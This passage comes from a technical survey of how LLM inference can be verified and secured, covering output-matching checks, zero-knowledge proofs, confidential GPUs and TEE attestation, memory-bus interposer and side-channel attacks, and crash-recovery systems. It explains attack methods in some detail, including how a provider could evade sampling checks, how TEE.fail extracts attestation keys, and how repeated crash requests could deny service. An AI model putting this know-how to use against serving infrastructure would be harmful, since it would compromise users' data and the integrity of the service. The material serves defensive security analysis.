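where s is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The letter v marks the token that the checker would have chosen, and c marks the one that the provider sent. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If their totals are 14.31 and 14.29, δ is 0.02, which could easily come from rounding.

In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, DiFR could distinguish 4-bit weights from the promised ones almost perfectly. Mixed hardware made small changes harder to detect. When honest results came from both A100 and H200 GPUs, DiFR had difficulty detecting that a provider had raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

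DiFR averages δ over many tokens and caps very large values, which suits detecting changes that affect every answer. But an attacker who changes one answer in a thousand would barely move the average. Karvonen and colleagues also describe scores that give more weight to rare, large differences, which would work better against targeted attacks.

Checkers can save work by testing only a random sample of answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) did this with TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on computers that outsiders contributed. The project rewarded workers for valid results and penalized them for invalid ones, and workers didn't know which results it would check. This deters people who want the reward, but not an attacker who wants to corrupt one answer and doesn't mind the penalty.

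In distributed inference, each operator runs a few layers of one model, and watchdog programs check the numbers the operators pass on. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spots of Detection* that one malicious operator could make the service nearly useless while keeping its changes within the normal range of rounding errors. The watchdogs often missed the attack or blamed an honest operator. Random errors of the same size did almost no harm, so a tolerance that seems safe in tests with random errors may not be safe against an attacker.

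### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

TOPLOC and DiFR also require the checker to have the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input.

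The proof has to cover the model's matrix multiplications, in which each result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the checker verify a total without repeating the whole sum. Each round uses a random challenge to halve the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes twelve rounds. A provider who claims a false total will almost certainly fail the check.

Creating such proofs is slow because they have to account for every intermediate value and use exact integers, often 256 bits long, instead of the low-precision numbers that GPUs process fastest (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The table shows some of the results collected in that paper. The comparison is only rough because the settings differ.

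| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s per run | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | one H100 |

The Attestable figure comes from the company's blog and is far ahead of the others. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would need weeks for a 2,000-token answer, but this assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Checking a proof is much faster than creating one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

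*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a valid proof may show only that some set of weights gives the output. A provider could then use weights that need hardly any computation, so the customer needs good reason to believe that the provider committed to the advertised model's weights.

Most of these systems also prove an integer version of the model, which can give different answers from the engine that serves customers. Song (2026) avoids this in *FlashProve-Next* by checking randomly chosen parts of the real computation, with a tolerance for each operation. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability

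(1 − σ)^k

The default settings take 105 samples from each of three groups, which makes the chance of missing a case where at least half the computation is wrong extremely small, even if a provider retries many times. With about half as many samples, proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds.

At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer without failing the check. Lowering the limit to 10 percent requires 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Even then, a provider could change a single word in a long medical answer and stay below the limit.

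## Trusted hardware and attestation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider ran the promised model, but it doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the provider. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can do both with much less computation. They keep the operator out of a program's memory and produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code the hardware loaded. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the server.

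LLM serving mainly uses three trusted hardware technologies. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine on the CPU by encrypting its memory and blocking the host's access to it. NVIDIA confidential computing, introduced with the H100's Hopper generation, extends this protection to the GPU and to traffic between the GPU and CPU. It requires a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a virtual machine, and TDX still relies on an SGX program to sign its attestations.

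### A confidential request, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a model on a rented H100 server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's side of the process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs many of the details that NVIDIA doesn't publish.

The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU accepts only firmware NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall then blocks the host from protected GPU memory and nearly all control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million register positions on an H100, 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of them do.

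Next, the CPU starts the protected virtual machine. It computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads, and encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

Next, the virtual machine checks the GPU. Each GPU contains a secret key from the factory, authenticated by NVIDIA's certificates. The GPU signs a report with up to 64 hashes of its firmware and settings, and a program in the virtual machine compares them with NVIDIA's approved values. If they match, the GPU is allowed to accept work.

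The hospital's software receives the CPU's statement together with the GPU's. It checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the serving software it expects. If both checks pass, it releases a decryption key or opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The CPU's statement should also cover the virtual machine's public key and a fresh random number from the client. Otherwise, the operator could divert the connection to another machine or present an old statement.

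The virtual machine decrypts the notes and turns them into tokens. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data again and places it in a staging buffer the host can see. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into its protected memory. The answer returns the same way. Every message uses a new counter value, so identical messages look different to the host, and the GPU rejects any message the host resends. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU erases its memory and keys.

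Models that span several GPUs also send data between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Hopper servers leave this traffic unencrypted and give all eight GPUs to one virtual machine. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt it.

### What it costs

*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) compared vLLM and SGLang on machines with Intel and AMD processors. Two confidential computing companies also published measurements: Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), and Phala in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

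| Study | Set-up | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Park and Thans | vLLM, several models | 1 to 13% |
| Park and Thans | SGLang, several models | 3 to 66%, often over 20% |
| Yin and Wang | mainly vLLM, B300 | 13 to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | standard engines, B200 | 30 to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | patched and tuned engine, B200 | about 1 to 3% |

The GPU's calculations barely slow down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Almost all the slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, because the CPU has to encrypt every command and piece of data. With a single connection to the GPU, transfer speed fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

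Confidential mode slows small, frequent exchanges with the GPU the most. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. They imitated a decoding step with about 181 commands, which took 6.4 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.6 without it. The slower commands explain at most about 60 percent of that difference, so other delays must also contribute. When they recorded the whole step once and sent it as a single command (a "CUDA graph"), the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

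Some features that normally speed up an engine slow it down in confidential mode. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the previous step's results are still transferring to the CPU. On the B300, this saved about 3 milliseconds per step without confidential mode but added about 4 milliseconds with it, because the encrypted transfers can't overlap. Turning the feature off recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. Park and Thans found that splitting long prompts into chunks also increased the overhead. Moving cached keys and values to the host's memory and back could make requests take up to 50 percent longer than recomputing the keys and values would.

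Users notice a larger slowdown than throughput figures suggest. In Park and Thans's tests with arriving requests, the added latency was often twice the loss in throughput, because requests also waited longer in the queue. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. Larger batches help because the GPU does more work per exchange, as *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200.

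Operators can achieve the 1 to 3 percent loss in Asad and Grunseid's best results only with patches and suitable workloads. Those who install a standard engine should plan for a larger loss. Yin and Wang's figures mostly come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

### Phala's dstack

Phala offers confidential servers to customers and has published much of its design. Its software, dstack, packages an application to run inside a TDX virtual machine with few changes to the code. Yin and Wang used it to run isolated tenants at the same time on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Each tenant could have one, two, four or eight GPUs, and a two-GPU tenant could move data between its GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. They used a test platform that was available for a limited time, so the results don't show how Phala's service performs under normal traffic.

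Each tenant can verify the CPU's attestation, the GPU's confidential mode and the health of its GPU connections. But the host runs the Fabric Manager, a program that configures the switch between the GPUs, and the tenant can't verify that program or the routes it sets. Encrypting NVLink traffic should limit what a wrong route reveals, though a malicious host could still interrupt the connection.

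Others besides Phala offer such protection. Meta, for example, runs a WhatsApp service on SEV-SNP, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

### Operators and other tenants

TEEs work best against a curious administrator or an outsider who has broken into the host. In confidential mode, such a person sees encrypted memory and traffic instead of readable prompts. Another tenant on the same machine has even less access, because each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine at a time. However, *EnclaveX* warns that Kubernetes administrators can reach the contents of confidential virtual machines, so the deployment tools need attention too.

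The host still carries the virtual machine's messages. Gu and colleagues found that it could see when the driver sent commands to the GPU and could infer something about the size of transfers from how long they took. It could also change unencrypted fields to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA.

*TDXRay* (2026) demonstrates a side-channel attack in which a malicious host recovers users' prompts without being able to read the contents of memory. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory locations it reads depend on what the user wrote, and the host can watch these locations. The paper reports that Intel said programs can prevent this by following its advice on side channels, and that AMD treats such attacks as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against. Intel's advice is technically sound, but a tokenizer that reads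 memory in the same pattern for every text would be slower, and developers of serving engines have had little reason to write one.

A malicious host may also exploit flaws in the TEE. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors that manipulates how the chip routes memory traffic during start-up. It let the host read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations without physical access, and it worked every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with this seed could presumably sign a false statement that the firmware is up to date, so a later update wouldn't make that chip trustworthy again.

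### Malicious requests and the limits of attestation

A TEE offers almost no protection against a remote client who attacks the engine through its normal interface. If a prompt exploits a flaw like the one in vLLM's tool-call parser, the attacker's code runs inside the protected virtual machine, where it can read prompts and weights. The client's earlier attestation was still correct. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that attestation identifies the loaded code but can't show that the code is free of flaws. It also doesn't record what happens to the program afterwards.

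Attestation lets a client refuse to use an engine with known flaws, provided the client knows which measurement belongs to which version. A measurement alone doesn't show which program is running, so the operator needs to publish the software or have someone independent inspect it.

Tenants who share an engine inside a TEE can still time its prefix cache, so they need separate caches or salts, as on any other server.

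The guarantee does not cover availability, because the operator can always unplug the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. Academic designs often have similar limits. For example, *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) protects LLMs on phones from a compromised operating system but excludes denial of service, side channels and physical attacks.

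### Reading keys from the memory bus

Physical attacks became much cheaper in 2025. Three attacks that year, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used interposers. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, where it can observe or change the traffic.

These attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the address, so writing the same data to the same place twice produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), SGX on ordinary PCs didn't have this weakness because its encryption changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase the supported memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

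Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used the repetition to steal Intel's attestation keys. To sign a statement, the processor picks a secret one-time number k and uses a few bits of it at a time to look up values in a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each table entry. When the processor later read an entry, they recognised it and learned the corresponding bits of k. One complete k is enough to calculate the private key d, because the signature (r, s) of a message with hash z satisfies

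d = (s × k − z) / r

where all arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. A single signature therefore revealed the key.

With that key, the researchers could sign a false statement that any computer was a genuine TDX machine. They attacked two applications built on Phala's dstack, one of them an interface for an LLM. Both ran without protection but passed the checks for TDX and NVIDIA confidential computing. The researchers passed the NVIDIA check without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from another computer. This worked because the attestation isn't tied to a particular virtual machine.

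Battering RAM changes addresses instead of just recording traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally during start-up checks, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt memory or replay old contents.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment | a module costing less than €50 | interposer and used test equipment, under $1,000 in total |
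| Access needed | the server's motherboard | a memory slot and control of the operating system |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Technologies affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. TEE.fail matters more than Battering RAM for current LLM servers because Intel's processors with TDX use DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms in the study. Once the equipment is in place, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

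Intel and AMD mostly declined to fix these vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent and did not plan to assign them CVE numbers. It takes the same position on TEE.fail. For attacks like Battering RAM, it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption through a processor update. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or for attacks that redirect addresses (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). However, it lists fixes from December 2025, as an extra precaution, for another physical attack that could run code on its security processor (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

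NVIDIA's position is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in June 2025. Two months later, the updated paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur still listed protection against interposers on DDR memory among the goals of confidential computing. NVIDIA depends on Intel or AMD for that protection, but neither company promises it.

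The vendors reasonably argue that few people can open a server in a guarded data centre, but the operator can, and many customers buy confidential computing precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. It still protects them against a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access, but much less against an operator determined to read their data. The danger is greatest in networks that let anyone contribute a machine, since an attacker can tamper with their own hardware at home.

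After TEE.fail, some services began checking where a machine is located or accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel suggests a similar approach, in which platform owners identify their own machines during attestation. These measures make the attack harder, but they require users to place some trust in the operator again, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether confidential mode stops Rowhammer

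On current NVIDIA GPUs, confidential mode probably offers no direct protection against bit flips. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU keeps data in its memory in plaintext, and Yin and Wang report that a firewall, not encryption, controls access to this memory. Asad and Grunseid, however, describe the data as encrypted and protected against changes. Gu and colleagues' analysis of the design is the best evidence that the memory is in plaintext. The normal speed of GPU calculations is weaker evidence, since fast hardware encryption might not slow them much either.

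A firewall checks which addresses a program reads or writes. Rowhammer changes a row without accessing it, so the firewall has nothing to block. The GPU relies on ECC and the memory chip's own countermeasures, as it does outside confidential mode.

Nobody appears to have tested Rowhammer on a GPU in confidential mode. The cards on which researchers have caused bit flips are from the Ampere generation, which predates NVIDIA's confidential computing. GPUHammer's website reports no bit flips on an A100 with high-bandwidth memory, the type that most large confidential GPUs use. Yin and Wang also ran confidential mode on a workstation-style card with GDDR7, and there is even less evidence about Rowhammer on that type of memory.

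Confidential mode limits who can attempt the attack because the GPU belongs to one virtual machine, and the attacker has to run code inside that machine, perhaps after exploiting the engine. The CPU also lets the GPU access only memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared, which should block a direct route from corrupted GPU page tables to the host's private data. But the GPU driver runs inside the protected virtual machine. If it trusts corrupted messages from the GPU, as the driver in the GPUBreach attack did, the attacker might take over that machine.

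TDX and SEV-SNP do encrypt the CPU's memory, in pieces of 16 bytes. A single flipped bit in the ciphertext turns the whole piece into random data when the processor decrypts it. This would spoil an attack like BlockJack, because the flip would scramble four entries in the block table instead of changing a 5 into a 7. A random 32-bit entry has only about one chance in eight million of matching a block number in a pool of 512, so the engine would probably crash before it leaked anyone's text.

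Encrypting model weights in CPU memory without an integrity check can make a bit flip more harmful. One flipped bit in the ciphertext can scramble a whole 16-byte block on decryption, and that block holds eight BF16 weights. A random BF16 number has an even chance of having a magnitude of 2 or more, so at least one of the eight will be that large in 255 out of 256 cases, and many would be enormous. A flip that would have changed one unencrypted weight by less than a percent could therefore ruin the model's output.

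Intel's optional integrity mode should catch such changes, because it stores a keyed check value with the data. The attacker could still stop the virtual machine by causing errors, but could no longer make it compute with the corrupted data unnoticed.

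## Restoring service after a failure

Many of the defences described so far stop the engine when they find something wrong. Stopping is usually better than returning a wrong answer, but someone then has to restore the service, and an attacker can try to stop it again.

### What a crash destroys

Large models rarely fit on one GPU, so operators run each copy of the model, called a replica, on a group of GPUs. With tensor parallelism, the engine splits every layer across the group, and the GPUs combine their partial results before the next layer starts. If one GPU in a group of eight stops, the other seven hold only parts of each layer and can't produce any tokens.

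A crash normally destroys the weights in GPU memory, the KV caches of all active requests, and the engine's setup, such as the connections between GPUs. The engine can reload the weights from disk and recompute the caches from each request's tokens, but this takes time. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on a cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 replicas. The median restart took 3.5 minutes. In at least 4,443 cases, apparently only the engine's process failed and the GPUs stayed healthy.

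When one replica fails, users of the other replicas also wait longer. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated a failure in a cluster with four replicas of a 70-billion-parameter model. While the failed replica was down, the average wait for a first token rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds. Only 2.7 percent of the requests in that period had been running on the failed replica. The others were slower mainly because the surviving replicas had to take over its traffic.

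### GhostServe

The simplest way to protect a KV cache is to keep a full copy in the host's memory, but with long prompts the copy can exceed 300 gigabytes. *GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao et al., 2026) reduces the memory needed by using erasure coding, which storage systems use to survive disk failures.

The simplest erasure code uses XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Suppose one GPU holds cache part A, 1011, and another holds part B, 0110. The engine stores A XOR B, which is 1101. If the first GPU loses A, the engine recovers it by computing B XOR 1101, which is 1011. The XOR of eight parts can likewise be used to recover any one of them from the other seven. More complex codes store two or more of these extra parts, called parity, and can recover that many lost parts.

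GhostServe processes a prompt in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. Each GPU computes its share of a chunk's cache, then the GPUs take turns, one per chunk, collecting all the shares, computing the parity and sending it to host memory. In the main tests, two parity parts protected eight shares, using a quarter of the memory a full copy would need. After a failure, the engine recomputes the first chunks while it fetches the parity needed to reconstruct the rest.

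On a server with eight H200 GPUs, GhostServe restored half the cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in under 5 seconds for 16 prompts of 64,000 tokens each. It slowed decode by less than 10 percent. For a prompt of one million tokens, it added 9 seconds to prefill, while full copies added 2.6 minutes. Its advantage over plain recomputation, which uses no backup, was smaller. With the same Llama model and a 15 percent failure rate, its median response time was 1.2 times better.

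Jayakody and colleagues simulated failures by wiping a GPU's memory buffers, so the GPU was available again immediately. After a real failure, the engine would first have to reconnect the GPUs and repeat its other setup steps, and the 5 seconds presumably doesn't include that time. GhostServe also can't continue without the failed GPU.

### RaidServe

*RaidServe* (2026) continues with the GPUs that remain. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, describe the design under its earlier name.

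Seven GPUs are awkward because attention layers consist of separate units called heads, which may not divide evenly among them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has eight sets of keys and values per layer, one for each GPU in a full group. With seven GPUs, one has to handle two sets while the others wait, which can double the time for attention. RaidServe instead gives each GPU one set of its own and a copy of the weights for the eighth, which each GPU handles for a different portion of the requests. It rotates the assignments from layer to layer so that the cache fills all the GPUs evenly.

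During normal operation, RaidServe copies the KV cache to host memory in the background. When a GPU fails, each surviving GPU loads part of the lost cache and only the weights it lacks. The remaining GPUs can keep the weights they already hold because the order of a feed-forward layer's hidden units doesn't affect the layer's output. The same property lets a dishonest supplier rearrange a model.

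On a server with eight H100 GPUs, recomputing the cache and reloading the weights took 22 seconds. Restoring the cache from the backup reduced this to 530 milliseconds, and loading only the missing weights reduced it further to 120 milliseconds. In a separate throughput simulation, Xu and colleagues allowed 10 seconds for each change in the number of GPUs, which is probably a safer figure for planning. Their tests cover the loss of up to three of the eight GPUs. The preprint doesn't report how much the backup slows normal operation, which matters because full copies to host memory more than doubled prefill time in one of GhostServe's comparisons.

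### KevlarFlow

*Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pipeline parallelism, in which each server holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Suppose each replica has four servers, and the third server of replica 1 fails. The third server of replica 2 holds the same layers and may also hold a backup of the lost cache. The three surviving servers of replica 1 connect to it and continue their requests. The shared server works for both replicas until a new server is ready.

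The tests ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 8 or 16 rented servers with one A10 GPU each. Recovery took 29 to 35 seconds on average. Qian and colleagues call this 20 times faster than existing systems, but they took the 10-minute recovery time for those systems from earlier work. It would be about seven times faster than the median of 3.5 minutes on NVIDIA's cluster.

| Design | Test hardware | Recovery time | Overhead in normal running | Failures tolerated |
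| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GhostServe | one server, eight H200s | under 5 s for half the cache | under 10% in decode | as many as parity parts, usually two |
| RaidServe | one server, eight H100s | 120 ms for weights and cache | not reported | up to three of eight GPUs |
| KevlarFlow | 8 or 16 servers, one A10 each | 29 to 35 s | 2.3 to 4.0% higher average latency | one server, or two in the larger cluster |

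The recovery times measure different things, so they don't show which design is fastest. The designs also suit different failures. GhostServe is useful when the GPU comes back quickly, RaidServe when a GPU is unavailable for hours, and KevlarFlow when a whole server is lost.

### Causing the same crash again

All three were designed for accidental failures, and apparently nobody has tested them against an attacker. Any claim about how they would behave under attack is therefore an inference from their designs.

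An attacker who has found a flaw like CVE-2026-54234 can trigger it again as soon as the engine returns, so fast recovery helps only if something limits how often the attacker can do this. At one attempt per minute, an engine that recovers in 6 seconds is available 90 percent of the time, one that needs 30 seconds is available half the time, and one that needs 3.5 minutes is available for 30 seconds in every four minutes.

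NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for running engines across many GPUs, can recover from an engine crash in about 6 seconds. It keeps a standby engine ready on the same GPUs. The standby shares the first engine's weights and uses an extra 4 to 8 gigabytes per GPU. After the standby takes over, Dynamo has to prepare another, which took 38 seconds in a test with the model GLM-5.2. If a second crash happened during that time, recovery would take about 25 seconds. The requests that crashed the first engine can also crash the standby. If the attacker instead causes an uncorrectable memory error, as GPUThor does, the GPU needs a reset, which also destroys the standby and the shared weights.

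Honest users can prolong an outage by retrying, because their retries can keep an engine overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a load test of vLLM in which clients retried after eight seconds, which raised the load by 35 percent. Limiting the queue and telling clients to wait varying times before retrying should help.

### Replaying the harmful request

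Most serving systems rerun interrupted requests on the surviving replicas. If one of those requests caused the crash, it may cause another.

When a worker fails, Dynamo can send a request's prompt and the tokens generated so far to a new worker, according to NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture*. This feature is off by default. NVIDIA's *Request Migration* suggests allowing three moves per request. With that limit, a request that always crashes its worker could crash four workers, but not the whole cluster. Dynamo doesn't move requests with structured output, because the new worker wouldn't know its place in the required format. That exception might also happen to stop some harmful requests from spreading.

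KevlarFlow is particularly vulnerable because one server works for two replicas after a failure. If that server continues the harmful request and also crashes, both replicas stop, and the eight-server test cluster had only two. KevlarFlow also drops its cache backups when GPU memory runs short. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with long requests before causing the crash, forcing the engine to recompute the interrupted requests.

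### Damage that recovery keeps

Recovery begins only after a failure is detected. The worst slowdown GRIEF found left the server running without an error, so a crash monitor would not have reacted. A flipped bit in a weight or cached value may not cause an error either. Jayakody and colleagues list silent data corruption among the faults GhostServe addresses, but GhostServe's recovery procedure starts after another part of the system detects the fault.

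Erasure coding can also spread an error. In the earlier example, suppose the last bit of B flips after the engine has stored the parity, so that B becomes 0111. If the engine then loses A, it computes 0111 XOR 1101 and gets 1010 instead of 1011. Both parts are now wrong. If a bit in A had flipped before the engine computed the parity, the engine would restore A with the flipped bit.

Full copies have an advantage here. If RaidServe copies part of the cache before an attacker flips a bit in the original, the copy stays correct, and restoring it removes the error. But if a corrupted weight produced wrong cache values, the copy is wrong too.

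Dynamo's shared weights create a similar problem. An ordinary restart reloads the weights, but Dynamo saves time by leaving them in GPU memory. Dynamo makes them read-only, which stops a faulty engine from overwriting them but doesn't stop Rowhammer. It discards the weights if the GPU reports a memory-integrity error. However, the GPU may not report an error if ECC is off or misreads a triple bit flip, and the standby would then continue with the damaged weights.

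### Quarantining requests

The system can stop a harmful request from spreading by holding back every request that was running at the time of a crash and retrying them on an isolated replica. If one request out of 64 is responsible, the operator can find it in six rounds by repeatedly testing half of the remaining requests.

This search can fail if the crash needs a combination of requests, because they may end up in different halves. The LoRA crash in SGLang, for example, needed ordinary and LoRA requests to overlap while the cache was nearly full, according to *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. When a crash is delayed, as that one was, the requests that caused it may already have finished. The operator would need to replay recent requests together, using a log that records their timing and cancellations. Because the log contains users' prompts,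 it needs the same protection as the prompts and should be kept only briefly.

Operators can also count how often each account was active shortly before a crash. If an ordinary account has a 10 percent chance of being active at any given moment, the chance that it was active at three unrelated crashes is one in a thousand. However, a large customer may be active at all of them, and an attacker can use a new account each time. Moving a suspected account to a separate replica would be fairer than blocking it.

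### Clean weights and caches

After a suspected attack, the operator should reload the weights from a copy the attacker couldn't change. A fast restart often reads the weights from the host's memory, where an attacker may have flipped a bit, so the engine should check their hashes after they arrive in GPU memory. It should also use a different GPU if possible, since the attacker may already know which memory cells in the first one are weak.

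Dynamo can speed up a clean reload by restoring a saved copy of the prepared engine while it loads the weights from storage. With vLLM and four models, this took 22 to 50 seconds, not including any hash checks. Dynamo makes the saved copy before the engine accepts its first request, so the copy contains no customer data, but the operator has to protect it as carefully as the weights.

This is still much slower than switching to a standby, and most crashes are accidents. Operators could therefore switch to a standby after a first crash and use the clean method if a second soon follows. On NVIDIA's cluster, each replica restarted about once every three days. If crashes were independent, only about one in 80 would be followed by another on the same replica within an hour. Real faults tend to occur close together, so false alarms would be more common than that, but each would delay recovery by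 less than a minute.

Suspect caches are harder to deal with because they are slow to recompute. Jayakody and colleagues cite 20 minutes for a million-token prompt on a 405-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. The engine also has to delete any backups and parity data it made from the suspect cache, or it may restore the error later.

The service should then regenerate the answer from the user's original prompt. Dynamo's replay normally continues from the tokens already generated, which works after an ordinary crash. But if the corrupted cache changed some of those tokens, the new worker would base the rest of the answer on the wrong text. A user who was reading the answer as it arrived will already have seen that text, so the service should tell them that it has replaced the answer.
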